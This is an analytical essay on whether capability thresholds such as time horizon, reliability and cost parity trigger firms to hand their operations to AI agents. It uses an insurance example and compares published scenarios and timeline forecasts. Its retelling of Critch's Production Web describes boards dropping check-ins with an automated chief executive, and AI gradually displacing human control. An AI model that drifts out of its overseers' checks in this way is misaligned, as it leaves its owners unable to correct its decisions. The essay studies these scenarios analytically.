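# Agent reliability and task length as triggers for handing a firm over to AI

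## The claim that capability thresholds trigger the handover

Companies have mostly used artificial intelligence (AI) as an aid. An employee asks a system for a summary, a draft or a piece of code, then decides what to do with the result. Developers now also sell agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. Because agents can carry out a piece of work instead of helping with it, a firm could transfer its work and decisions from people to AI systems, in one step or several. This transfer is called a handover. Its most complete form is full AI operation, in which AI systems do and check the firm's routine work and make its operating decisions, though humans may still own the firm.

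Some writers expect the handover to depend on a threshold, meaning a level of reliability, task length or cost at which a firm's best choice switches from one way of working to another. In the strongest version of this claim, agents improve steadily, by amounts that outsiders can measure. For years a firm is right to keep its people, because an agent that fails too often, or loses track of its task after an hour, costs more to supervise than it saves. Then agents improve enough to save more than their supervision costs. The firm's competitors face the same costs and savings, so most of the work passes to agents within months.

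*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a reason the change might come late and all at once. Firms must rebuild their workflows before they can get much out of half-capable models, and rebuilding is slow. A "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins the company like a new hire and uses the same software as everyone else, would require far less rebuilding. If such an agent arrives before firms have finished integrating weaker models, much of the economic value will arrive with it. Aschenbrenner called this a "sonic boom" effect, though he wrote only that the jump "could be somewhat discontinuous". Benjamin Todd emphasizes task length. He argues that people still do most knowledge work because real jobs are long, ill-defined and full of context, and that AI's ability to complete increasingly long tasks suggests this is about to change.

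The claim has three parts, and each can be false while the others are true. The first is that a measurable trigger exists. The second is that capability is the binding constraint, meaning that relaxing it would speed up the handover while relaxing other constraints would not. The third is that the switch is abrupt. A firm might hand over work once agents reach a measurable level of reliability, but do so one task at a time over fifteen years. Another might switch in a month because a new chief executive ordered it, with agents no better than they were the year before.

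### Four stages in a claims department

An imaginary insurance claims department of forty people is a useful running example because its work ranges from trivial, such as paying for food that spoiled in a power cut, to very hard, such as settling disputed factory fires.

In stage one, AI assists staff. A claims handler asks it to summarize a vet's invoice or draft a letter, and does everything else themselves.

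In stage two, AI does whole tasks and staff check its work. Project Nemo, which the insurer Allianz runs in Australia for food-spoilage claims, roughly fits this stage. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that share the work on each claim, including a planner that starts the workflow, an agent that verifies that the policy covers spoilage, and another that confirms that there was a storm. A human makes the final payout decision, according to Insurance News. Allianz reports in *For People. For Pets. For Trust* that the processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from around seven days to less than one.

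Stage three begins when AI runs a function and staff handle only the exceptions. Economists have long called this management by exception. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, analyse it using the theory of knowledge hierarchies, in which organisations save their experts' time by passing only the hard problems up to them. In stage three, agents take over the lower levels of the hierarchy, which people have always filled. Allianz's German pet insurance business has gone some way towards this, processing 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025.

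Stage four is full AI operation. In the claims department, agents would now settle the factory fire claims too, check one another's files, and decide how hard to pursue suspected fraud and which repair firms to use. Full AI operation describes a whole firm, so agents would run underwriting, sales and finance in the same way.

A real department will be at different stages for different types of claim, and these stages are not always visible from outside. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring AI use from production records, therefore sorts agent work by outcome: finished without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden by a human, escalated to a human by design, or abandoned midway. This sorting reveals two cases where a department's apparent stage is misleading. A department whose staff approve every file without reading it looks like stage two but has reached stage three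 without planning to. If the agent's permissions force it to escalate every non-trivial claim to a human, the department looks like stage one or two however good the agent is.

The step from stage two to stage three matters most for the threshold claim because it removes the human check. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that getting nine tasks in ten right can be enough for an assistant, but that the same agent may be "an unacceptable autonomous system" if nobody can tell in advance which tasks it will get wrong. So an insurer that knows what success rate justifies stage two still knows little about when to enter stage three.

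The capability level that justifies a handover may be higher than that of the staff. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as new information even where both drew on the same facts. In this model, there is always some level of AI capability beyond which the AI alone does better than the person does with its advice. If the two share most of their information, the AI only has to overtake the person to reach that level, but the level is higher if they share less, because the person still adds something. A claims handler who reads the same file as the agent adds little, but one who has also spoken to the policyholder may be worth keeping long after the agent becomes better at reading files.

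### Task length, error rate and cost parity

Three measures compete for the role of trigger.

Task length usually means an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures difficulty, though it is easy to misread as the time an agent can work alone. Volume doesn't make a task longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, processing a year's worth of vet bills is a short task repeated many times, while a factory fire that takes one adjuster sixty hours of connected work is a long task.

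The error rate on multi-step work depends on an agent's reliability, meaning how often it succeeds at a given kind of task and how consistently it does so when the task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. Suppose two agents each get 90% of an insurer's claims right. The first always succeeds on nine types of claim and always fails on the tenth. Its consistency is 1, and it is ready for stage three because the claims department can send the tenth type to a person. The second has a 10% chance of failing on any claim, which gives a consistency of 0.64. It is not ready, because the department cannot predict which claims need a person.

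Cost parity is the point at which an acceptable result costs the same from AI as from staff, including checking, reruns and the damage from errors. Suppose a handler paid $40 an hour spends half an hour on a pet claim, so the claim costs $20. An agent costs $1 to run and $2 in spot checks, and makes two more wrong decisions per hundred claims than the handler would. If each wrong decision costs the insurer $400, the extra errors add $8 a claim, bringing the total to $11. If each costs $1,000, they add $20, bringing the total to $23. The insurer should switch to the agent only in the first case, even though the agent and its error rate are the same in both.

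Any of these measures can pass its mark while the other two fall short:

- **Task length alone.** An agent reaches a 50% time horizon of sixty hours on work like the factory fire. It still botches about half of such files, and someone must find out which half and do them again, so neither the error rate nor the cost is acceptable. METR (2026), in a note by one of the main authors of the original time-horizon paper, warns against exactly this inference: some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.
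- **Error rate alone.** An agent handles ten-minute spoilage claims almost without fault, because it works through each one thirty times and compares the answers. The computing bill exceeds the handler's wage, and the agent cannot take on a fire.
- **Cost parity alone.** The agent in the $11 case makes more mistakes than the staff and does nothing longer than half an hour. The insurer should use it anyway, because the mistakes are cheap.

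Real insurers seem to have started with this last kind of claim. Allianz notes that 95% of its Australian spoilage claims are for 500 Australian dollars or less, which limits the damage from a wrong payout.

Of the three, cost parity is closest to the decision a firm makes, since the other two feed into it. It is also the hardest for an outsider to observe, because it depends on each firm's wages, checking costs and losses. Anyone can look up time horizons, but applying them to a claims manager's decision takes a long chain of assumptions. This is a problem for the idea of a measurable trigger, because people can track time horizons but the firm should act on cost parity.

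### Capability as the binding constraint

Capability limits the handover at the insurer if a better agent would speed it up with everything else unchanged. A better agent would make no difference if it could not read the policy records because they sit in three old systems with no common format.

Some evidence from insurance supports the second picture. CIOL's *OutSystems Brings Agentic AI Into Insurance Claims Processing* reports a 2026 survey in which 42% of insurance IT respondents named legacy systems and fragmented data as a barrier and 39% named integration. OutSystems ran the survey and sells software to fix these problems, which is a reason to trust the figures less.

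Aschenbrenner gives defenders of the threshold claim a good reply. Integration is hard because present agents need custom connections to a firm's software. An agent that could open the three old systems and use them as a clerk does would need no such connections, so the "integration barrier" is partly a lack of capability. How much of the barrier more capable agents would remove is an open question, and it may be the most important disagreement in the subject.

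Educating Silicon's *Capability is Half the Constraint*, an essay by a former startup founder, goes through a company of 99 people role by role and asks what the AI of 2028 could replace once the firm had fully absorbed it. He guesses that the headcount would fall by about 20%, to 79. The biggest uncertainty is the sales team of 50, because an agent could in principle follow the call scripts, but shopkeepers might not want to talk to it. If selling by agent worked, the cut could reach 70%. This is one man's estimate for one firm, but it identifies a constraint that no improvement inside the firm removes, which is what customers, partners and investors will accept. An insurer faces the same constraint with claimants, repairers and opposing lawyers.

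### Abrupt for a task, a firm or an economy

"Abrupt" also needs a scale. A switch can be abrupt in one task, in one firm or in the whole economy, and people often take evidence of an abrupt switch at one scale as evidence of one at another.

The handover of a single type of task is almost bound to be abrupt. If the insurer sends each type of claim to whichever worker is cheaper, a small fall in the agent's cost can move every pet claim at once. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) builds a formal model on this rule, counting risk as a cost for both the human and the agent. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) finds a similar switch for a user who cannot check individual tasks and must adopt the system for all of them or none. In that model the average return per task is 1 − 1/R, where R is a ratio that rises with reliability, and the user adopts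 once R reaches 1, where the return is zero. Because the return then rises smoothly as R increases, a sudden jump in adoption need not mean a sudden jump in value.

A firm's tasks may reach their thresholds at very different times. If pet claims switch in one year, windscreens two years later and factory fires a decade after that, the department changes gradually, even though each step is sudden. Two things could bring the steps closer together. The first is the cost of reorganising. Chatterji and colleagues observe that a firm with many stacked processes pays heavily to rearrange them, which gives it a reason to wait and then change a lot at once (it also gives new firms, which have nothing to rearrange, a chance to move first). The second is the speed of AI progress. According to the METR note of January 2026, time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. If that pace carried over to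 claims work, thresholds that differed sixfold in task length would be reached within a year of each other, and the forty people in the department would find the change abrupt even if capability had risen gradually.

Differences in timing between firms also smooth the change across the economy. If a hundred insurers each switched overnight, but on dates scattered over ten years, the industry as a whole would change gradually. Educating Silicon compares this to freezing water, where crystals form in favourable spots and spread slowly while most of the water stays liquid. In that account, coordination slows the spread, because a firm cannot delegate fully to its agents until the firms it deals with have done the same. Banerjee and Singh describe how adoption could instead speed up. Users share the cost of training an AI system, so each adopter makes it cheaper for the next, and a whole industry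 could tip. Aschenbrenner's sonic boom is a claim about the whole economy, and neither a cost rule for single tasks nor an account of one fast-moving firm is enough to support it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Written scenarios show how their authors think the handover would work and whether they name a measurable trigger, but they cannot show that the mechanism is real. Forecasts give a date or probability that can be checked against later events, provided the forecaster defined the event tightly. Calculations of errors and costs give firm answers from assumed inputs, and most of the result often depends on the assumption that mistakes at different steps are independent. Economic models can establish which conditions produce a jump, but not whether those conditions hold. Banerjee and Singh say their model identifies the cheapest allocation of work and does not forecast what firms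 will do.

Controlled tests measure capability directly, but on tidier work than insurance claims. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly drawn from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its human baseline is closer to a new hire than to a claims handler with ten years' experience. The tests are also weakest at measuring very high reliability, where the threshold claim most depends on them. An insurer deciding whether to drop the human check would want a figure such as a 99% time horizon. According to the METR note, current benchmarks cannot measure this, and doing so would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones.

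Trials in which agents run a small business test the whole job at once, including the parts nobody thought to put in a benchmark. They provide little evidence of how an established insurer would reorganise around the same agents.

Only working firms can show adoption itself, but their slow adoption today doesn't settle whether the threshold claim is right. If it is, very little should happen before the threshold, so slow adoption fits both this claim and the view that firms are slow whatever agents can do. The informative cases are narrow tasks on which agents have probably passed the threshold already, such as small pet and spoilage claims. For these, we need to know how quickly the work moved to agents once they were good enough, and what stopped it where it stopped. Allianz's 49.7% covers a single year, so it is compatible with a sudden jump in 2024, a slow climb over a decade, and a limit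 that better agents would not raise.

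## What written scenarios name as the trigger

Nobody has yet observed an established firm go from its first AI assistant to full AI operation, so the only complete accounts of that transition are written scenarios. Seven of them, published between 2021 and 2026, are detailed enough to examine what moves a firm from one stage to the next. Some attribute the move to a better agent and others to fear of a rival, while two mostly describe a firm that AI already runs. Only one ties a stage to a level on a public benchmark, and it presents that level as uncertain.

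### When a better agent arrives

The clearest capability trigger is the drop-in remote worker. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought chatbots fell short of such a worker in three ways. They lacked the background that a new hire picks up in the first month from company documents and colleagues. They could not use a computer as a person does, joining calls and opening applications. They could think productively for only a few minutes at a time.

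Aschenbrenner gave a scale for thinking time in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. Hundreds of tokens correspond to a few minutes of human thought, hundreds of thousands to a working week, and millions to several months. Tokens are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure the quality of the work. In October 2025 the consultancy BCG reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 could work on a multi-step task for more than 30 hours. At Aschenbrenner's pace of 100 tokens a minute, 30 hours is about 180,000 tokens, which falls in the working-week range of his scale. BCG still judged a firm without staff infeasible for now.

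Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom", the jump in economic value when the remote worker arrives, depends on how quickly firms integrate weaker agents compared with how quickly AI capabilities improve. Suppose the insurer with the forty-person claims department needs three years to connect weaker agents to its old record systems. If the remote worker arrives after two years, the insurer abandons the project and gets most of the benefit at once. If it arrives after six, the insurer has already had three years of benefit from the weaker agents, so the new one adds less. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that integration will be slower, but he gives no figure for how long it takes, so an observer can't use his argument to predict the size of the jump.

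*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is far more specific, following a fictional AI developer, OpenBrain, month by month. In early 2026 its AI resembles a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. By January 2027 every researcher manages a team of AIs. In March an internal model becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. By June most of the human researchers have nothing useful to add, and by September they relate to the AIs roughly as a board of directors relates to a company. OpenBrain moves from supervising AI work to nearly full AI operation in about eight months.

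The March step is based on METR's finding that time horizons on coding tasks were doubling every four months from 2024 onward. If the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 AIs would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled human years. In the story this is enough for a superhuman coder, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they are highly uncertain what time horizon that requires. A few months later they delayed their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

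The story's estimate of how much research would slow without humans would be more useful to a firm. In June 2027, OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs at ten times the speed it would have without AI, and removing all the humans would slow it by half. The AIs alone would run at about five times the unaided speed, and the remaining staff double that. A real company could estimate the same quantity by leaving one team's agents alone for a month and measuring how much its output fell. If output didn't fall, the staff would no longer be adding anything, regardless of benchmark results.

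Ordinary firms in *AI 2027* have a different experience, because OpenBrain decides what they can buy. It keeps its second and third generations of agent to itself for months. In July 2027, after weaker competitors release capable models of their own, it puts Agent-3-mini on sale at a tenth of the cost of the full model. Silicon Valley reaches a tipping point, and the hiring of programmers nearly stops. The change is abrupt partly because OpenBrain's models had been improving steadily while its customers waited, so they skipped a generation when it finally released one. Consultants who integrate AI into businesses also do very well that month, which suggests that firms need help putting even this agent to work.

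Aschenbrenner, like Kokotajlo and colleagues, treats an AI developer as the firm that matters most. He accepts that regulation or social choices could slow the rollout in medicine and law, but he thinks his wider argument only needs models to automate AI research. A coding milestone makes sense as a trigger for a company whose main work is code, but it is a poor guide to when an insurer should let agents settle claims for factory fires.

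### When rivals force the change

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) includes a story called the "Production Web", one of several about how humanity could die out without any single AI or company causing it. The story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff itself.

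From then on, companies automate mainly because of competition. Those that automate their decisions can negotiate faster and handle more deals, so the others fall behind, and the most automated companies come to trade mostly with each other. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies.

Critch doesn't give an error rate, task length or price for the algorithm, so readers couldn't tell whether a new planning method matched the one in the story.

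He might reply that this doesn't matter, because the story ends the same way when he retells it with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of losing their customers to digital currencies. He compares automation to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. Competitive pressure, he argues, keeps automation on course in a similar way. This is a good argument that the order of automation is unimportant, but it doesn't test the story's opening, because all three versions start from the same algorithm and assume that companies that hold back will lose.

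Critics asked why owners would lose control of a company if its AI manager did what they wanted. Critch's answer describes the last step of a handover better than the story does. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly with the board. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip more and more of them, even if it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each board does this while wishing that other companies' boards would stop.

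In this account, boards remove the human check even though the AI has not improved, because competition lowers the reliability they require. If that is right, the threshold for full AI operation depends partly on what rivals are doing, so testing agents alone could not identify it.

In Pyramid replacement, a 2025 scenario about large white-collar firms, the same pressure starts at the bottom of the hierarchy and moves up. Companies first hire fewer entry-level staff, then stop hiring them, and then dismiss the juniors they still have. AI then takes over almost every role below the top executives, who end up directing agents. In a few firms, the board finally dismisses the executives too, because AI systems that follow everything the company does can run it better. Pyramid replacement presents this ending as its least certain part, since long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might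 keep human chief executives ahead.

A new generation of AI triggers each step in the scenario, but the scenario describes the generations only loosely, for instance by how long they can work without intervention. The closest it comes to a milestone is an example set in 2030, in which an AI system works 20% faster and 10% better than any junior employee and costs $10,000 a year for the same work, at least 80% less than the employee. A firm could check those figures in a trial, but to establish cost parity it would also have to include the cost of supervision and mistakes.

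In this scenario, managers keep staff on even after AI has plainly made them redundant, out of inertia and for the sake of appearances, until a recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason to cut. An outsider who saw layoffs cluster in a downturn would therefore struggle to separate the effect of AI capability from that of the downturn.

The hiring freeze that comes first would reduce staff slowly, even if the agents improved suddenly. If the forty-person claims department lost 15% of its people a year and replaced none of them, it would still have about eighteen after five years.

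### Descriptions of the finished firm

*What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025) starts after the trigger, assuming AI that can do basically anything a human can. It gives no stages or date. A company made up of such workers could copy its best engineer, or an entire team that had worked well together. A central AI could absorb what all the copies learned, whereas a human chief executive sees only reports and dashboards. Each role would cost as much as the computing it used. The chief executive might be the most expensive, and Patel thinks Google could reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI in that role.

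Several of the advantages Patel lists depend on AIs communicating with each other. An agent might pass everything it knows to a copy of itself, but it has to write a memo for a human manager. If most of the benefit comes from exchanges between AIs, replacing a tenth of the staff gives the firm much less than a tenth of the gain, and replacing the last few people gives it a great deal. The final step would then be sudden even for a firm under no pressure from rivals. Patel doesn't draw this conclusion, and it holds only if AI workers can merge what they know.

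BCG imagines an insurance executive who wakes to news of a competitor that has no employees, charges premiums 50% lower, and settles claims in minutes. Within hours, the executive's company has lost much of its market value.

The premium cut is hard to believe. Suppose an insurer pays out $65 in claims for every $100 it collects. If all its other costs and its profit disappeared, it could lower premiums by only 35%. To halve premiums, it would also have to pay out less, by choosing its customers better, catching more fraud or refusing more claims. BCG advises large companies and uses the story to urge them to become "AI-first", so the story may be somewhat exaggerated.

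BCG cites task length among its evidence that technical barriers are falling, but its figures show how easily people misuse this measure. It reports that leading models could work alone for just over an hour in May 2025 and for more than 30 hours by September. That is nearly five doublings in four months, or one about every 25 days, but the same article puts the doubling time at three to seven months. It also gives a figure of seven hours for Opus 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5. Most likely, the one-hour figure is a time horizon and the 30-hour figure is how long a newer model kept running.

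The mistake hardly affects BCG's argument, because BCG lists hurdles to running a firm without staff and names no task length at which it would become possible. Agents must learn to coordinate with one another, manage a company's records, and deal with customers, regulators and payment systems. No country recognises an AI as a legal person, so human founders would still have to sign documents and take legal responsibility. Customers might doubt that a new AI-only insurer would honour its policies, and BCG suggests that an established insurer could guarantee them. A more reliable claims agent would not remove that doubt by itself, since policyholders would first need to see the insurer pay claims. BCG expects firms without staff to appear first in digital industries such as software and algorithmic trading, and doesn't know whether they are five or fifteen years away.

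### One company, role by role

The most concrete scenario is Educating Silicon's role-by-role count from March 2026. Its author used to run Pointy, a startup that supplied a hardware device to shops.

His total of 79 remaining staff, out of 99, counts all 50 of Pointy's inside sales staff as staying, though he can't say whether none or all of them would go. The 20% cut is therefore the low end of his range. Among the other 49 staff, 20 posts go, a cut of 41%. These include all ten data cleaners, six of the eight people in customer support, and one post each in engineering, marketing, finance and office management.

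Few of the 29 posts that remain outside sales are kept because AI can't do the work well enough. The clearest case is the two product managers, who stay because he thinks AI still lacks taste and creative insight. Two more people stay to assemble, test and dispatch the devices. Eleven engineers stay because there was always more to build than they could manage. Most of the others stay to deal with people: partnership staff meet clients, marketers go to trade shows, and an HR officer handles disputes. The three leaders stay partly because there are still employees to lead, so their posts might go soon after the rest.

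Headcount is also a poor measure of a handover, because AI could be writing all of Pointy's code in 2028 without changing the size of its engineering team.

Customer support comes closest to having a measurable trigger. Fin, a support agent from the software company Intercom, resolves 73% of cases, and that rate is rising by about one percentage point a month. Two more years at that pace would bring it to 97%. But text conversations made up only about a quarter of Pointy's support work. Most of the rest was phone calls to customers about problems with the device, and he guesses, without much confidence, that customers would accept a call from an AI. If the agent resolved even slightly fewer cases than a person, the difference could easily justify paying a person's salary.

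Selling is harder, and better agents might at first make it harder still. If an agent could sell Pointy's device by phone, every other supplier would soon use agents too, and shopkeepers would get far too many calls. Shopkeepers might then use their own agents to screen them. The seller's agent would then be talking to the buyer's agent, which could recommend a product to the shopkeeper and perhaps eventually buy it. Raising money could change in the same way. Investors' agents would first take over from junior staff in approaching startups, and much later an investment committee might consist entirely of AI models.

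Pointy could not have brought about either change alone, and an agent that tried to raise money from a human investor would probably do badly. The author therefore thinks firms must wait for one another before they delegate fully. Economists also model this kind of waiting formally. He considers firms run only by AI "clearly the destination", but expects the share of business done between agents to rise slowly over many years. An insurer could measure that share directly by counting the claims it receives from policyholders' agents and the repair quotes it receives from garages' agents.

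### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Stages | What moves firms on | Measurable? | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2021 | Software advises managers, then directs staff, then replaces everyone | A new planning algorithm, then the danger of falling behind | No level given for the algorithm; the gap between automated firms and others would be visible | Most workers go "within a few years" |
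| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Chatbots, then agents that need integrating, then drop-in remote workers | Workplace background, computer use and longer thinking | Partly: tokens are countable, but he sets no success rate | By about 2027, with a possible jump |
| Patel, 2025 | The finished firm only | Human-level AI, as a premise | No | None given |
| Pyramid replacement, 2025 | Hiring slows, then juniors, managers and executives go in turn | New AI generations, rivals and recessions | Cost and quality against junior staff, yes; the date of layoffs, no | One layer at a time, without dates |
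| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI assists researchers, works in teams under them, then runs the research | A superhuman coder; for other firms, a cheap public release | Yes: an 80% time horizon of years, though the authors doubt the level | About eight months at OpenBrain |
| BCG, 2025 | Agents under human supervision, then a firm with no employees | Progress on technical, legal and trust hurdles | Task length, but with no level named | Five years or fifteen |
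| Educating Silicon, 2026 | 99 staff fall to 79, and much later perhaps to none | AI able to fill each role, then customers and investors with agents of their own | Yes in principle, role by role | 2028 for the first cut, many more years for the rest |

The scenario writers don't claim much confidence in the details. Patel is 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the events they describe for 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. A coherent scenario can still be unlikely, because each added detail makes it less probable even while making it easier to picture. Agreement among several scenarios is also weak evidence, because they share sources. *AI 2027*, pyramid replacement and BCG all rely on the growth in task length, and the pyramid account quotes Aschenbrenner.

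### Taking away the milestones, then the rivals

Removing a milestone from a scenario is a simple test of whether it causes anything. Without the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research doesn't accelerate, the later models don't arrive on schedule, and the plot stalls. Aschenbrenner's milestone matters as much. If his agent can't use ordinary software, the insurer is back to connecting its old record systems one by one, and there is no boom. Critch's scenario needs some technical advance to start, but almost any would do. BCG's 30-hour figure triggers nothing, since dropping it would leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

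The scenarios can also be tested by removing competition. An insurer without competitors would still hire Aschenbrenner's remote worker to save money. In the Production Web, managers would still buy the assistant because it raises profits, but their boards would have no reason to cancel the check-ins. In the pyramid scenario, shareholders would still want higher profits, but redundant staff would probably keep their jobs for longer. Cheaper and better agents are enough to explain why AI takes over tasks, but Critch's explanation of why firms also give up the last human checks depends on competition.

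Competition does not always speed up the handover to AI, though. If Pointy had built a successful sales agent, its rivals would have copied it and annoyed the shopkeepers until the approach stopped working. A firm that automates its own claims processing doesn't face this risk, because its agents work just as well when competitors do the same.

The scenarios that rely on competition from rivals therefore require customers to notice the difference between an automated firm and a slower one, care about it, and switch. In pet insurance, policyholders would have to switch from insurers that take a week to pay claims to ones that pay the same day or charge less. None of the seven scenarios estimates how big the difference in speed or price must be before enough customers switch to threaten the slower firm.

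## Forecasts that put a number on the trigger

Forecasters have to define the event they are forecasting, which scenario writers can mostly avoid. The most detailed attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose main milestone is the "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treats this milestone as reached when an AI company, forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers before it gave up using AI to write software.

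### From a time horizon to a date

The simplest version of the forecast needs three numbers: agents' current time horizon, the horizon an automated coder would need, and the time the horizon takes to double. The wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon).

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from this calculation but adjusts it for changes in the pace of the trend. Investment, chip production and research staff can't keep growing at their present rates, which should slow the trend, while AI that helps with AI research should speed it up. The model therefore tracks horizons against "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computation used to train the leading model, scaled up to account for better algorithms and data.

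The required horizon is a guess. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a hundred-year horizon would be needed. In April 2026 he cut his median requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three years is about 1.6 doublings beyond one year, so at four months per doubling, the cut alone brings the date forward by a little over six months.

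His median for the automated coder moved further than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Going from an eight-hour task to one that takes a working year of 2,000 hours requires eight doublings, so the faster pace saves a year. Lifland, who uses 4.5 months, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo made the cut because a model seemed very good to him, not because he had seen a company hand over its coding at a lower horizon than he expected. Such an impression is a fair reason to change a forecast, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to use the number as a trigger. A measurable trigger is supposed to keep a firm from having to rely on one expert's impression.

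The requirement also has to account for the difference between test tasks and real work. One method in AI 2027's 2025 *Timelines Forecast* estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added the time needed to get from there to a system that could handle real work at a leading AI company. Its median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028. The method that extended the horizon trend gave January 2027 if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it didn't.

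The overview of the newer model lists no such step, so the required horizon presumably accounts for the difference. That may be why the requirement is as long as a year, even though few engineers spend a year on a single task. It also makes the number hard to apply to other firms. An insurer with three old record systems is further from test conditions than a software company is, so it would need a longer horizon however difficult its claims are.

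### If doublings keep getting shorter

The model's most important assumption is that each doubling needs less effective compute than the one before. Lifland gave two reasons for this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). First, if AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its horizon will have no upper limit, so the curve must at some point rise to infinity. Second, he thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because an agent that can manage a century of work can already plan, notice its mistakes and change its approach. He now gives accelerating growth a probability of about 90%, up from 45% in the 2025 forecast.

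A simplified example in calendar time shows how much shrinking doubling times matter. Suppose agents can do eight-hour tasks, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. Agents would reach a one-year horizon after about 23 months and a hundred-year horizon after about 31 months. If every doubling took four months, they would reach those horizons after about 32 and 58 months.

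With accelerating growth, people can disagree a hundredfold about the required horizon and still agree on the date to within nine months. That agreement is useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't help an insurer decide whether the agent on sale today is good enough.

The date becomes very sensitive to the rate of acceleration instead. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's author suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value, and prefers a model with 8 parameters to the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33.

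The evidence for acceleration is thin. Lifland expects success rates to fall less steeply with task length as agents get better at long work, but told AXRP that this doesn't seem to be happening yet. Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing this to AI companies greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. On this view, the companies could not keep expanding it at that rate.

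Kokotajlo also worried that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time people doing. If so, outsiders would be unable to follow the trend around the time he forecast it would matter most.

### Measuring the speed-up instead

In its latest update, from August 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The group kept the horizon method but added two others. In one, it extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company and guesses how much the company would earn on reaching the milestone. The other, which the group gives the most weight, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

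In the simple version of this method, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. He assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

Uplift is more clearly connected to a firm's output than time horizon is, but nobody knows its current value. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April 2026, and they may well have overestimated. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay fixed, a current uplift of 4x puts the automated coder in autumn 2027, and 1.04x puts it in spring 2030.

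The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

Overall, the August forecasts are slightly earlier than April's medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030. In a comment on the AI Futures Project post, a reader quotes the forecast website's figures for Kokotajlo under the uplift method alone: a median of October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, puts 60% on an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All of these dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown imposed by governments.

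### A panel's date for eight-hour tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions about AI to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters (people with accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The panel's early rounds included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In 2026 the institute asked when a model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

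The experts' date implies a sharp slowdown. A horizon that doubles every four months grows about 4,000-fold in four years. If that pace held and agents reached an 80% horizon of eight hours only in 2030, their 80% horizon in 2026 would have been about seven seconds. Agents were already far past that, since Lifland notes that they completed the vast majority of tasks that take people less than a minute. The experts may expect investment to level off, or they may not have had the trend in mind.

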